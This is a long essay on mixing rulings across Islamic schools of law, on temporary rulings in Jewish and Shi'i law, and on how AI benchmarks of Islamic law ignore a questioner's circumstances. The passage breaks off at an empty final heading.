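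Opponents of talfiq disagree about what counts as a single matter. Ashraf Ali Thanawi (d. 1943), a leading Hanafi of British India, forbade mixing within one act but allowed it across two. Under this rule, a man may wipe less than a quarter of his head in ablution, as the Shafi'i school allows, and then not recite the opening chapter of the Quran behind an imam, as the Hanafi school teaches. Neither school would accept the whole sequence, but Thanawi considered ablution and prayer separate acts. Al-Qarafi, who was stricter, told muftis not to let a Maliki omit rubbing the body in the ritual bath on Shafi'i authority, because the Maliki would then leave out the opening formula, "In the name of God", when he prayed. Malik would reject the prayer because of the bath, and al-Shafi'i because of the missing formula. Thanawi's rule would permit this combination.

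### Resolution 70, condition by condition

The best-known modern attempt to set limits is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993), usually known as Resolution 70 (1/8). The academy belongs to what was then the Organization of the Islamic Conference, and is a different body from the Mecca academy that defended the four schools in 1987. "Exemption" is the English version's word for *rukhsa*. The resolution separates concessions that the law itself grants for an excuse, which all jurists accept, from the lenient opinions of particular jurists. It permits people to use lenient opinions, though not from desire alone, and sets six conditions:

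1. *Jurists recognise the opinion and have not called it aberrant.* This excludes "You may marry her for one month." Some early Meccans allowed temporary marriage, but Usmani lists it among the opinions that jurists universally condemned. Hardship cannot make it available to a Sunni.
2. *The person needs the opinion to escape hardship.* This excludes "yes" as an answer to someone who says only that he prefers the other school's rule. The hardship may be an individual's and need not reach the level of *darura*.
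3. *The person can judge such matters himself or relies on someone who can.* This excludes "Choose whichever view you like" as advice to a layperson. It also leaves open whether he may rely on an AI system alone.
4. *Using the opinion does not lead to a forbidden mixture.* This excludes an answer that gives the easy part of a ruling and leaves out the requirements that come with it.
5. *The opinion is not a means to an unlawful end.* Melchert (2025), in *The Relative Lenience or Strictness of the Sunni Schools of Law*, gives an example of an opinion that people could abuse in this way. Al-Shafi'i, alone among the four founders, tolerated a sale on credit in which the seller then buys the goods back for less cash, which amounts to a loan at interest. The condition excludes "Use al-Shafi'i's rule" as an answer to someone who asks how to get such a loan.
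6. *The person feels at ease with the opinion.* This excludes "You may" for someone who believes that the borrowed ruling is wrong and that he is cheating. A grader can apply this condition only if the questioner says how he feels.

For public matters, the resolution also requires competent scholars to decide together, so one mufti's opinion would not be enough to change a country's banking rules.

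It then forbids talfiq in five circumstances. The first is mixing from desire or in breach of the six conditions. The second is mixing that overturns a court judgment. If a Hanafi judge gives a man's neighbour the right to buy a piece of land ahead of him, the man cannot then adopt another school's view that neighbours have no such right. The third is mixing that undoes something a person has already done on a jurist's authority. For example, a man who married without the consent of the bride's guardian, as Hanafi law allows, cannot later escape the consequences of a divorce by adopting the Shafi'i view that the marriage was void. The last two are mixing that contradicts a consensus and mixing whose result no qualified jurist accepts.

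The academy's definition of talfiq is broader than its last prohibition. In Usmani's translation, which is clearer than the academy's own English text, talfiq means a combination that none of the jurists *whom the person is following* would approve. The last prohibition covers only combinations that *no* jurist would approve. This difference may matter for the man who touched his wife and cut his finger. In the Maliki school, bleeding does not break ablution, and touching a woman breaks it only if sexual pleasure is involved. If the touch involved none and he had washed as Malik requires, Malik would accept his ablution even though Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i would not. On a literal reading, his combination would then be talfiq, but the last prohibition would not cover it.

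### A Hanafi traveller who combines two prayers

Muslims pray five times a day, and each prayer has its own period. The Shafi'i school lets a traveller perform the noon and afternoon prayers together in the period of either one, and do the same with the sunset and night prayers. The Hanafi school allows this only during the pilgrimage to Mecca, at Arafat and Muzdalifa. But My Religion Islam notes that a Hanafi may use another school's rule in dire need.

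The classic statement of this permission is in *al-Durr al-Mukhtar*, a Hanafi handbook by al-Haskafi (d. 1677). After ruling out combining prayers, al-Haskafi says there is no harm in following another imam in necessity, provided the person follows everything that imam requires. His reason for this condition is that a ruling patched together from several schools is void by consensus.

Kandi applies this to travel in *For How Many Days Can a Hanafi Combine His prayers*. When a Hanafi combines prayers, his ablution, his prayer, its timing and the length of his trip must all satisfy Shafi'i law. The length matters because the schools disagree about when a visitor stops being a traveller. The Malaysian Mufti of Federal Territory's Office explains that in the Shafi'i school, a person who intends to stay somewhere for four full days, not counting the days of arrival and departure, becomes a temporary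 resident. The Hanafi limit is fifteen days.

In the table, a Hanafi with a real need performs the afternoon prayer early, straight after the noon prayer. Apart from the fact in the first column, he meets every Shafi'i condition.

| What he does | Is the afternoon prayer valid in Shafi'i law? | Is it valid in ordinary Hanafi law? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | Yes | No, its time has not begun |
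| Cuts his finger after ablution | Yes, bleeding does not break it | No, for two reasons |
| Touches his wife's hand after ablution | No, his ablution is broken | No, its time has not begun |
| Combines during a planned ten-day stay in one town | No, he is no longer a traveller | No, its time has not begun |
| Prays behind an imam without reciting the opening chapter | No, the recitation is required | No, its time has not begun |

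In the first two rows, he can rely on al-Shafi'i for the whole prayer. In the others, he wants to use al-Shafi'i's permission to pray early but has not met al-Shafi'i's conditions for doing so. He cannot go back to Hanafi law for the missing part, because Hanafi law rejects the early prayer altogether. An answer such as "You may combine, since the Shafi'i school allows it" is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions.

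Al-Haskafi also forbids delaying the noon prayer into the time of the afternoon prayer, but the late prayer still counts as a make-up, whereas a prayer performed before its time does not count at all.

Thanawi's distinction between acts would change the third row. If ablution and prayer are separate acts, the traveller may follow the Hanafi school in his ablution, which remains valid even though he touched his wife, and follow al-Shafi'i only in the prayer. Rabbani and Kandi do not allow this. Rabbani reasons that purification is a precondition of the prayer, so it must be valid in the same school.

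Jurists also disagree about how much need is enough. The man who wrote to Rabbani was attending an intense three-day training course, which is short enough to combine prayers under Shafi'i law. Rabbani still told him to pray each prayer on time. He suggested that the man keep his ablution between prayers, wear footgear he could wipe without taking it off, and leave out the optional prayers if necessary. Kandi expects few or no occasions on a trip when combining is unavoidable.

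Another alternative comes from a dispute about the Prophet's practice. Fussilat's *Combining Prayers in Travel* distinguishes actual combination from apparent combination, in which a person performs the noon prayer at the very end of its time and the afternoon prayer as soon as its time begins. Hanafi jurists interpret many reports about the Prophet this way. A traveller who is free for half an hour spanning the end of the first period and the start of the second can pray both without taking an opinion from another school.

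Other scholars are more permissive. IslamOnline's *sticking to a specific madhhab in ibadat* says that a Hanafi who combines prayers because of genuine hardship breaks no principle of his school. In *Combining prayers in the Hanafi Madhab*, Akram Nadwi says that many Hanafi scholars in Syria and India combined prayers when they travelled, and that he allows it for both travellers and the sick. Rabbani and Nadwi could therefore give the same Hanafi traveller different answers.

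### Wives of missing husbands

A borrowing with far larger effects concerned women whose husbands had disappeared, a problem rabbis also face with the *agunah*. Under the traditional Hanafi rule, such a woman remained married until the court could presume her husband dead, which might mean waiting until he would have been ninety. Maliki law let a judge set a period of four years, after which she observed a widow's waiting period and could then remarry.

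Usmani notes that Hanafi jurists had already allowed muftis to use the Maliki rule. Thanawi worked out the details of this borrowing in the early 1930s, in a book whose title means roughly "The Effective Device for the Helpless Wife". Maliki law also helped where a woman under British rule had no Muslim judge to go to, because it allows a group of Muslims to annul a marriage.

Thanawi's use of that procedure shows how much his rule about separate acts permits. Hanafi law holds that a man's unlawful sexual relations with certain of his wife's relatives, such as her mother, make the wife permanently forbidden to him. Thanawi kept this Hanafi rule but let a Maliki-style panel annul the marriage. He treated the ground for the annulment and the body that grants it as separate issues. A jurist who treated the annulment as a single issue could call this talfiq.

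India's Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act followed in 1939. The bill's statement of reasons said that Hanafi law gave deserted and mistreated wives no way to get a divorce from a court. It cited Thanawi's book and said that Hanafi jurists permit the use of another school's law when their own causes hardship. The Act lets a wife ask a court to dissolve her marriage if nobody has known her husband's whereabouts for four years. The decree takes effect after six months, unless he reappears in that time and satisfies the court that he is ready to resume his duties as a husband.

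The Act turned a rule borrowed out of need into an ordinary legal right. A wife has to prove that her husband is missing, but not that she is destitute or follows a particular school. However, Thanawi's scheme depended on the judge being a Muslim, and the Act does not require this. A woman with a decree who asks whether she is allowed to remarry may therefore get a clear "yes" from a lawyer and a more hesitant answer from a mufti who follows Thanawi.

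### Al-Sha'rani's scale

All the jurists discussed so far start from one ruling that normally applies to a person, and let him leave it for a reason. The Egyptian mystic and Shafi'i jurist Abd al-Wahhab al-Sha'rani (d. 1565) rejected that starting point. In his book *al-Mizan* ("The Scale"), he argued that the founders of the schools were all correct, because God intended their disagreements. *The ‘Scale’ of ʿAbd al-Wahhāb al-Shaʿrānī* (2023) traces the idea to apparent contradictions in the Quran, the Prophet's example and the practice of his Companions. Most scholars explained many of these by saying that a later text had cancelled an earlier one. Al-Sha'rani thought this had rarely happened and that the texts were meant for different people.

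Every disputed question therefore has a strict ruling and a lenient one. A Marmara University thesis, *Abdülvehhâb Şa’râni’nin el-Mizan eserinin tasviri ve değerlendirilmesi*, explains that the strict ruling is for people strong in faith and body, and the lenient one for weaker people. In Melchert's example from prayer, Malik, al-Shafi'i and, in the better-known version of his view, Ibn Hanbal require the opening chapter of the Quran, while Abu Hanifa accepts any passage. Al-Sha'rani assigned the strict ruling to the spiritually mature, who can perceive the whole Quran in the chapter's seven verses, and the lenient one to novices.

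Sometimes the more lenient rule is the one for the mature. Three of the founders discouraged judges from trading on their own account, since people might offer a judge good deals to win his favour. Abu Hanifa allowed it, and al-Sha'rani reserved this ruling for the mature, presumably because they can resist the temptation. Some questions have more than two levels of strictness. If a person misses prayers while unconscious, al-Shafi'i excuses him from making them up, Ibn Hanbal requires him to make up all of them, and Abu Hanifa requires it only if he was unconscious for less than a day and a night.

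On this theory, c affects every disputed question, even when the questioner faces no hardship. But he may not simply choose between the strict and lenient rulings. Al-Sha'rani insisted in his introduction that the two levels are ranked by ability, so the lenient answer is wrong for a person who can manage the strict one. He compared this to the rule that a person who can wash with water may not use dust instead.

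#### A radical or a conservative?

Historians disagree about how far al-Sha'rani's theory departs from tradition. Ibrahim (2013), in *Al-Shaʿrānī’s Response to Legal Purism*, places it in the dispute over crossing school boundaries. A conference abstract that shares his vocabulary, *Al-Sha'rani's al-Mizan*, argues that al-Sha'rani sided with the jurists who let people in need choose easier rulings, and that he pushed the law towards relativism by replacing one truth with several. Pagani (2004), in *The meaning of the ikhtilāf al-madhāhib*, considers him a conservative who adapted the mystical teaching of Ibn Arabi to an age in which people followed established schools, and who gave those schools a spiritual justification without questioning their authority.

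The two readings are partly compatible, because a theory can protect the schools and still weaken a believer's commitment to any one of them. If all four are equally close to revelation, none can claim to replace the others. Melchert considers this important to the book's setting, since the Ottomans favoured the Hanafi school. But the same equality gives a Shafi'i with a weak constitution a reason to follow Abu Hanifa. The historians mainly disagree about how much weight to give this second consequence.

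#### The purist objection

Purists hold that a person should follow the ruling most likely to express God's will, not the one that suits him. Al-Shatibi believed that only one of two disagreeing jurists can be right, so his view rules out al-Sha'rani's theory. Al-Sha'rani can answer that his theory does not let people follow their desires, because God has assigned each ruling to a type of person. Cambridge Muslim College, summarising a book by Samer Dajani, likewise says that this tradition of flexibility allows no laxity and requires people to be rigorous with themselves.

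That answer depends on people judging themselves honestly. According to the conference abstract, only the person's own view of her spiritual and physical strength limits her choice. A person who wants the easy ruling has a motive to think herself weak, and nobody else can easily check. A mufti can at least partly see illness and poverty, but he can't see weakness of faith.

Another difficulty is that the founders derived their rulings from evidence and did not present them as advice for different types of people. *Al-Mizan* generally explains the wisdom of each position instead of its proof, so a reader learns how making the opening chapter optional might help novices, but not why Abu Hanifa adopted that rule. A grader can therefore use the theory for a questioner who follows al-Sha'rani, but should not attribute his categories to the Hanafi or Shafi'i school.

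#### Is one school easier than the others?

The Hanafi school has a reputation for lenience, and Melchert used *al-Mizan* to test it. He took a random sample of two hundred pages and recorded the first question on each for which al-Sha'rani gave exactly two positions. He then counted how often each founder held the lenient one:

| Founder | Lenient | Strict | Lenient share that Melchert reports |
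|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Hanifa | 88½ | 76 | 61% |
| Al-Shafi'i | 76 | 67 | 53% |
| Malik | 73 | 70 | 51% |
| Ibn Hanbal | 70½ | 71½ | 50% |

Melchert concludes that the Hanafi school's reputation for leniency is correct, though perhaps by a narrower margin than some have supposed. However, the figures for Abu Hanifa are inconsistent, because 88½ lenient and 76 strict positions give a lenient share of 54%, not 61%. The 76 is most likely a misprint for 56, which would give 61% and bring Abu Hanifa's total close to those of the other three. If 76 is right, the Hanafi lead is small enough to be due to chance.

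Even if one school were more lenient overall, it could still be strict on a particular question. The Hanafi school, for example, is the strict one on combining prayers and was the strict one for wives of missing husbands. Lenience also depends on whose interests one considers. Al-Sha'rani pointed out that a rule that is strict towards the seller is lenient towards the buyer. A buyer and a seller who each ask for the easier ruling in the same dispute are therefore asking for opposite answers.

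## What is a temporary ruling, and when does it expire?

An authority issues a temporary ruling to deal with a particular crisis, and the ruling expires when the crisis ends or on a date the authority chose. The Hebrew term is *hora'at sha'ah*, "an instruction for the hour", which suspends a rule of Jewish law to meet an immediate need, usually that of a whole community. By contrast, a Hanafi traveller's permission to combine his prayers by Shafi'i rules when in real hardship is a standing part of the law, and nobody has to announce it. With a temporary ruling, the same person in the same situation can get one answer in March and another in May, so c, the circumstances of the question, has to include a date.

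### Elijah's altar and the emergency powers of courts

The biblical model is the prophet Elijah's contest with the prophets of Baal on Mount Carmel (1 Kings 18). Elijah built an altar there and offered a sacrifice, although the Temple already stood in Jerusalem and the Torah forbade sacrifices anywhere else.

The Talmud (Yevamot 90b, translated on Sefaria) discusses Elijah's sacrifice while asking whether sages can ever tell people to do what the Torah forbids. Deuteronomy 18:15 commands Israel to listen to a true prophet, and the rabbis inferred that people must obey him even if he tells them to break a commandment for the needs of the hour. This verse proves only that prophets have this power. The Talmud then asks why sages should not have it too, and answers that "safeguarding a matter is different". Elijah broke one law to stop people from worshipping idols, and sages may likewise tell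 people to break a law only to protect observance of the law.

The same discussion includes two court cases, which also appear at Sanhedrin 46a. Under Greek rule, a court stoned a man for riding a horse on the Sabbath, which only rabbinic law forbids. Another court flogged a man for having sex with his wife in public under a fig tree. Rabbi Elazar ben Ya'akov explained that neither man deserved his punishment, but "the hour required it", because people had grown careless about the Sabbath and about modesty. An emergency ruling can therefore make the law harsher as well as more lenient.

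Maimonides turned these cases into a general rule in his code (Laws of Rebels 2:4, in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Rebels 2*). He allowed any court to suspend even the words of the Torah temporarily if this would bring many people back to religion or keep many from other sins. He compared the court to a doctor who amputates a hand or foot to save the patient. However, the judges may not make their ruling permanent "and say that this is the halachah."

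Later in the chapter, Maimonides explains why a court may not suspend a commandment permanently. The Torah forbids adding to its commandments or taking any away, and he took this to forbid presenting a change as permanent Torah law. For example, the Torah permits cooking chicken in milk. A court may forbid it as a precaution if it says that the ban is its own, but it adds to the Torah if it claims that the Torah forbids it. A court that suspends a commandment must likewise admit that the commandment still exists. A temporary ruling therefore changes the answer to "May I do this now?" but not the permanent law. Elijah's sacrifice is a precedent for the power to suspend a rule, but it does not permit anyone to build another altar.

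An ordinary rabbinic decree, by contrast, remains in force even after the reason for it has gone, if a court issued it and the whole people accepted it. A grader therefore has to know which kind of ruling an old prohibition is before dropping it because its purpose has disappeared.

### Who may issue one?

Maimonides's phrase "any court" could mean every rabbinic court or only the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of seventy-one judges, which no longer exists. *Hora'at Sha'ah* (2001), an article in the *Jewish Political Studies Review*, favours the broader reading because Maimonides used such powers himself. He abolished the prayer leader's repetition of the Amidah, the central prayer of each service, because worshippers in Egypt were talking and walking out during it. This is only partial evidence, since the repetition is a rabbinic enactment and the case does not show that a later court may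 suspend a law of the Torah.

Joseph Caro allowed courts in any period to impose emergency punishments, with the consent of a leading scholar or the town's leaders. Abraham Isaac Kook allowed a ruling to break Torah law only if it was necessary to save the entire Jewish people. Single rabbis have set aside customs on their own authority. Moses Feinstein let people recite certain penitential prayers early in the evening, although custom reserves them for after midnight, because they would not have come later. Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century, once recited a blessing at night that Ashkenazic custom allows only when the congregation reads from the Torah. He first told those present that he was acting under a *hora'at sha'ah*, so that nobody would treat the custom lightly afterwards.

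A temporary ruling can last without such a warning, and sometimes even with one. The legal historian Menahem Elon observed that some have become a permanent part of Jewish law. Ovadia Yosef insisted that Maimonides had abolished the repetition only for his own time and place, but noted that Egyptian practice followed Maimonides. The Torah requires the land of Israel to rest in the sabbatical year, and Kook described his arrangement for farming in that year as an emergency measure to save Jewish agriculture. Israel's Chief Rabbinate was still using a version more than a century later. Recording each renewal as a new ruling with its own dates is safer than treating the first ruling as permanent.

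### The tobacco ban in Iran

Twelver Shi'i jurists distinguish a primary ruling, which applies to an act in itself, from a secondary ruling, which applies because of special circumstances. Some writers use "secondary ruling" only for restrictions or duties that a jurist attaches to a normally neutral act, while others also use it for exceptions such as necessity.

The best-known example began in March 1890, when the Shah of Iran granted a British concession-holder a monopoly over the country's tobacco. Merchants stood to lose their livelihoods, and many Iranians resented foreign control of a crop they grew and smoked. In December 1891, an order appeared in the name of Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading Shi'i jurist of the time, who lived in Samarra in present-day Iraq. It declared that using tobacco was now equal to war against the Hidden Imam, the leader whose return Twelver Shi'is await.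 Some people suspected the order was forged until Shirazi confirmed that it was genuine.

Iranians across the country stopped smoking. The Shah first cancelled only the domestic part of the monopoly, and the boycott continued until he gave up the export part too. In January 1892 Shirazi lifted the ban.

Before the ban, a believer could smoke or abstain. For about two months he could only abstain, and then both options returned. The ban narrowed the permissible set without changing the primary ruling on tobacco. In theory, a secondary ruling lapses by itself when its cause disappears. A smoker in Isfahan could hardly judge whether a half-cancelled monopoly still counted as a cause, but he didn't have to, because Shirazi announced that the ban was over.

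It is less clear whom the ban covered. As a fatwa, it would have bound only Shirazi's own followers. Ruhollah Khomeini, who later led Iran's revolution, argued in his 1970 lectures on Islamic government that Shirazi had issued a governmental order, which other jurists also had to obey. If Khomeini was right, a Twelver who followed another jurist had to stop smoking too.

Roman Catholic canon law has more explicit rules about expiry. Canon 85 of the 1983 Code defines a dispensation as the relaxation of a merely ecclesiastical law in a particular case, so unlike a Jewish court's emergency ruling, it cannot relax divine law. A dispensation needs a just and reasonable cause (canon 90), and one for continuing use ends when its cause has certainly and completely ceased (canon 93). If a priest dispenses a patient from abstaining from meat on Fridays because of her treatment, she has to abstain again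 once the treatment is over. Two first cousins who marry under a dispensation use it only once, so they remain married even if its cause later ceases.

### A Passover meal by video call

In spring 2020, Israelis were told to stay away from elderly relatives because of the coronavirus. Passover began on the evening of 8 April with the Seder, a ritual meal at which children question their elders about the Exodus. Many families planned to meet by video call, but Orthodox Jews do not use electronic devices on festivals.

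On 24 March, the Association of Scholars of the Maghreb in the Land of Israel, a group of rabbis mostly of Moroccan origin, permitted videoconference calls at the Passover Seder in a letter. The letter had fourteen signatories according to *In Rejecting the Zoom Seder, What Did Orthodox Jews Affirm?* (Saiman, 2020) and *14 Sephardic Orthodox rabbis say Passover Seder can be held via videoconference* (Jeffay), but fifteen according to *The Zoom Seder Controversy* (Dunner, 2020), which includes a full translation.

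The signatories allowed the call only because of the emergency, only on Seder night of the Jewish year 5780, and only for those who needed it. The computer and the program had to be running before the festival began, so that nobody would have to operate them afterwards. If the screen went dark, the family could turn it on again, relying on the rabbis who permit switching on electrical devices on festivals.

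That last step shows that the letter was not a *hora'at sha'ah* in Maimonides's sense. Saiman explains that the signatories relied on a lenient opinion rather than suspending an undisputed law. Most rabbis now reject that opinion, but Jewish law sometimes allows reliance on such opinions in urgent need. Many North African authorities had permitted switching on electric lights on festivals. One of them, Shalom Messas, restricted his permission to cases of great need after he moved to Israel and found that most of his colleagues disagreed. The ruling was temporary because the signatories gave it an end date, partly to answer the worry that people would go on using video calls at later festivals.

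The signatories also gave reasons specific to that year's Seder. Some young people might not attend one at all without their grandparents, and isolated old people might fall into despair. They compared their permission to treating a patient with a non-life-threatening illness on the Sabbath.

Opposition came quickly from almost every part of Orthodoxy. David Lau, the Ashkenazi chief rabbi, called the ruling "irresponsible, beyond ridiculous". On 31 March (Jewish Journal, *Israel’s Chief Rabbinate Says Virtual Seders Aren’t Kosher*, 2020), he and the Sephardic chief rabbi, Yitzhak Yosef, forbade Seders by video call. They accepted that loneliness hurts, but said only the need to save life could justify breaking the festival's laws this way, and suggested a call before the festival instead. Hershel Schachter, a senior American authority, likewise made an exception only for people whose mental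 illness could lead to life-threatening self-harm.

Other critics worried more about what would happen during the call. David Stav, who heads a modern Orthodox organisation, expected the connection to fail and people to be tempted to repair it. Menachem Perl, whose institute designs devices for Sabbath use, asked how an old person who wanted to go to bed was supposed to end the broadcast. These objections have some force even if the signatories were right about electricity, because their permission to turn a dark screen back on did not obviously cover adjusting the sound or ending the call.

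Stav also wanted rabbis to decide case by case. One signatory, Moshe Suissa, said he had approved an answer to a congregational rabbi about isolated people in a condition "bordering on" danger to life, and never meant it as a ruling for everyone. Another signatory, Yonatan Sarour, said he did not permit operating a computer on a festival under any circumstances. According to Dunner, the association reissued the letter without eight of the original fifteen names. Bachner reports in *Israel's chief rabbis say Passover Seder can't be held via videoconference* that two of the remaining rabbis, Yehuda Shlush and Rafael de Loya, publicly stood by the permission.

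In Deccan Herald's *Passover on Zoom*, a Jerusalem woman said she planned to call her 76-year-old mother on Seder night, in keeping with the rabbis' ruling. Saiman's impression, which he admits is anecdotal, is that few people used the ruling unless they would have called anyway.

The permission expired after Seder night under its own terms. *May we celebrate Passover using Zoom* (2021), a blog post from the following spring, defended it as legally unremarkable, given what Moroccan rabbis had said about electricity. If so, rabbis could have issued a similar permission for 2021, but the old one had still expired. The new permission would also have needed different conditions because the 2021 Seder fell on a Saturday night. Anyone who wanted the computer running in advance would have had to start it before the Sabbath began on Friday and leave it on for more than a day.

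### What the reference set has to record

The reference set needs to record who issued a temporary ruling, whom it covers, what condition triggered it, and when it starts and ends.

| Ruling | Issuer | People covered | Trigger | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition of the Amidah | Maimonides | His community in Egypt | Disorder during the repetition | From his time there; no end date, and it became local practice |
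| No tobacco | Shirazi | His followers, or all Twelvers if it was a governmental order | The British monopoly | December 1891 to January 1892 |
| Seder by video call | Fourteen or fifteen rabbis, several of whom withdrew | Isolated elderly people and their families | Pandemic restrictions | Before sunset on 8 April 2020 to the end of Seder night |

Saiman quotes a typical headline about the video calls, "Senior Orthodox Rabbis Allow Zoom for Passover Seder Due to Coronavirus". Suppose a tester records this in a reference set as "Orthodox Jews may join a Seder by Zoom." In 2026, a woman asks whether her grandmother, who cannot afford the flight to Israel, may join the family by Zoom. The grader then accepts "yes", although the permission ended six years earlier and never extended to relatives kept apart by the cost of travel.

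Adding the date alone would not be enough. In April 2020, the letter was not meant for a healthy student who was celebrating with his parents but wanted to see his friends on screen. It was meant for people such as a widow living alone, but if she followed the chief rabbis, her answer was still "no". The letter is also unclear for Jews abroad, who hold a second Seder on the following night, because the signatories wrote about only one Seder night.

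Two other permissions from the same spring need different entries. Or Zarua, a New York synagogue, allowed its members to use video software for "5780 alone" and said this did not apply in future. Katz, in *Hilchot Zoom*, permitted a call where extreme isolation might endanger a person physically or mentally. He was writing about that year's Passover, but his reason, danger to life, overrides festival law every year. A reference set that gave his ruling the same end date as the other two would mark a correct answer wrong for a suicidal patient in 2026.

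Whether a temporary ruling applies depends on when the person acts, which may not be when he asks. The answer to "Was my grandfather allowed to join by video in 2020?" can be "yes" today if the grandfather met the conditions and followed one of the rabbis who stood by the letter. A Twelver who smoked in the summer of 1891 did not break Shirazi's ban, because Shirazi had not yet issued it.

When a ruling has no stated end, the entry should say what would end it and when somebody last checked whether that had happened. For the tobacco ban, "until the monopoly ends" would have been too vague in the weeks after the Shah cancelled half of the monopoly. With "until the Shah cancels the whole concession and Shirazi lifts the ban", a grader would have known which answer to accept.

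## Do existing tests of AI systems take circumstances into account?

Researchers have published at least four tests of AI systems on Islamic law since 2025. In most of them, the accepted answer depends on the school of law. None of the four tests checks whether a model changes its answer when only the questioner's situation changes. They also don't cover Jewish law, so they can't show how a model would answer the poor woman with the doubtful chicken.

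### Answer keys that change with the school

The FiqhQA test by Atif and colleagues has 120 questions about worship, charity, marriage and divorce. It covers settled rulings and leaves out fatwas. Each question is in English and Arabic and has four reference answers, one for each Sunni school, taken from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. The prompt names a school, and the grader compares the model's reply with that school's answer.

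FiqhQA keeps the question fixed and changes only the school of Islamic law. Its average score does not show how well a model adapts to the school. For example, the schools split two against two on the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere, so a model that ignores the school and always replies "not prescribed" gets two of the four answers right. Where all four schools agree, ignoring the school does not lower its score. To measure adaptation, a tester would have to count how often the model changes its answer when the schools differ and keeps it when they agree.

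Atif and colleagues tested six models in 2025. GPT-4o did best in English, with 46% of its answers fully correct, 38% partly correct and 17% wrong. In Arabic, only 28% were fully correct, the same as for Fanar, a model built for Arabic. GPT-4o's English score was 56% for the Hanafi school but 37% for the Maliki school, perhaps because the web holds more Hanafi material. The researchers write that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not have this gap, but in their results it scored 50% on Hanafi questions and 34% on Maliki ones.

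GPT-4o also drafted the questions and answers from the encyclopedia's rulings and marked the models' replies. People checked the drafts, and human markers agreed with GPT-4o fairly well in English and less well in Arabic. But helping to write and mark the test may have given GPT-4o an advantage over the other models tested.

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers more areas of law and more schools. An expert in Islamic law drew questions from 38 legal texts on subjects such as contracts, family law and crime. The texts represent the four Sunni schools, the Twelver and Zaydi branches of Shi'i law, and the small Zahiri school. The test has 718 items in 13 task types, and each item has one reference answer.

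Prompts in this test can include a block of context that gives a book's title, author, school, period and page, to specify whose opinion the model should report. The block doesn't describe a person who wants to act on that opinion.

GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the nine models, 67.65%, and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest, 30.96%. Each overall score is the plain average of 13 task scores, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. One answer in the five-question task changes the overall score by about 1.5 points. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two points, so the ranking of the top models is less certain than scores with two decimal places suggest.

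### Four valid answers and no questioner

IslamicMMLU, a test by Abdelaal and colleagues, has 10,013 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 4,000 concern Islamic law, and the rest concern the Quran and the reports of the Prophet's words and deeds. The legal questions come from a twentieth-century encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. 3,200 of them have one correct option. The other 800 have four valid options, one from each school, and include no information about which school the questioner follows.

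The researchers count how often a model chooses each school in those 800 answers, rather than marking the answers right or wrong. They assume an unbiased model would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came very close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and the models specialised in Arabic chose the Hanafi answer 32–33% of the time. More accurate models tended to be more balanced, with some exceptions.

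Some of these figures conflict. Abdelaal and colleagues measure each preference with a chi-squared statistic, which grows as the choices move away from an even split. After correcting for testing 26 models, they found a significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5, whose statistic was 16.06. But if GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer for 35.6% of 800 questions, its statistic would be at least 48. Either some results come from fewer questions or one of the numbers is wrong.

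An even split would also serve questioners poorly. One of the 800 questions concerns a previously married woman who wants to marry without a guardian. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid. The other three options are different wordings of the view that it is invalid. A model that divided its choices evenly would give a Hanafi woman the wrong answer three times out of four, and a model that picked at random would look free of bias. The 800 questions show which school a model defaults to when it has no information about the questioner, but not whether it would use her school, or any hardship she faced, if she mentioned them.

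On the questions with right answers, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.8% across the whole test and 89.1% on law. When Magdy (2026) announced the public rankings in *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard* in March 2026, Gemini models held the first three places, followed by GPT and Claude models. Fanar-Sadiq, the best Arabic-specialised system, was eleventh of 26. The leaderboard accepts new models, so the rankings may have changed since launch.

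GPT-4o, the best model in FiqhQA, scored 78.5% on the law questions, more than ten points behind Gemini 3 Flash. The two tests have different formats, and choosing an option is easier than writing an answer. Still, the gap is a reason not to judge newer models by GPT-4o's 46%.

### Reciting an exception and applying it

Some questions in these tests concern exceptions. One in IslamicMMLU is about when the Shafi'i school drops its objection to writing on graves, and the correct option is the grave of a scholar. Another is about how the schools disagree over travellers who shorten their prayers. Answering it requires knowing that the schools variously classify the practice as a duty, a strongly recommended practice or a concession, but does not require deciding whether a particular person counts as a traveller.

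In a worked example from the prompts of Elmahjub and colleagues, based on a nineteenth-century Twelver text, the question is whether a Muslim may sell weapons to enemies of the faith, and on what condition. The reference answer forbids the sale if it would help them against Muslims and permits it during a truce. The model only has to recite that condition. To find out whether it can apply the rule, a tester would have to ask "May I sell them weapons?" twice, once with a truce mentioned and once without.

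These models have difficulty even reciting conditions. When Elmahjub and colleagues asked for the exact conditions that a jurist sets, for example for a type of sale, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 56%. GPT-5 scored 83% on questions about the reason behind a ruling. The researchers conclude that the models can reason from general principles but lack precise knowledge of the texts. This is a serious weakness for questions about need, because exact conditions decide who qualifies. A model might explain well why necessity permits eating pork but omit the condition that no lawful food is available, and so give permission to someone who has bread.

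Twelve questions in IslamicLegalBench come closer to applying the law, because the model has to extend a rule to new facts. In one, the model must apply the ban on selling what one does not own to a car that the seller plans to buy next week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered ten of the twelve correctly, but only seven when the prompt also contained worked examples. Twelve questions are too few to explain that drop. The new fact in the car example is an ordinary term of the sale, so it belongs in q, the question. A test of c, the circumstances, would add a fact such as the seller's urgent need for money.

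Elmahjub and colleagues also cite Ibn al-Qayyim's warning that the same legal principle can lead to different results in different circumstances. They treat their false-premise questions as evidence that AI systems often fail to take this into account. But most of those questions attribute a book to the wrong author, school or century, and the others misstate a legal condition. A model could catch all of these errors and still give the same answer to a starving man and a well-fed man.

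### Points for conditions and exceptions

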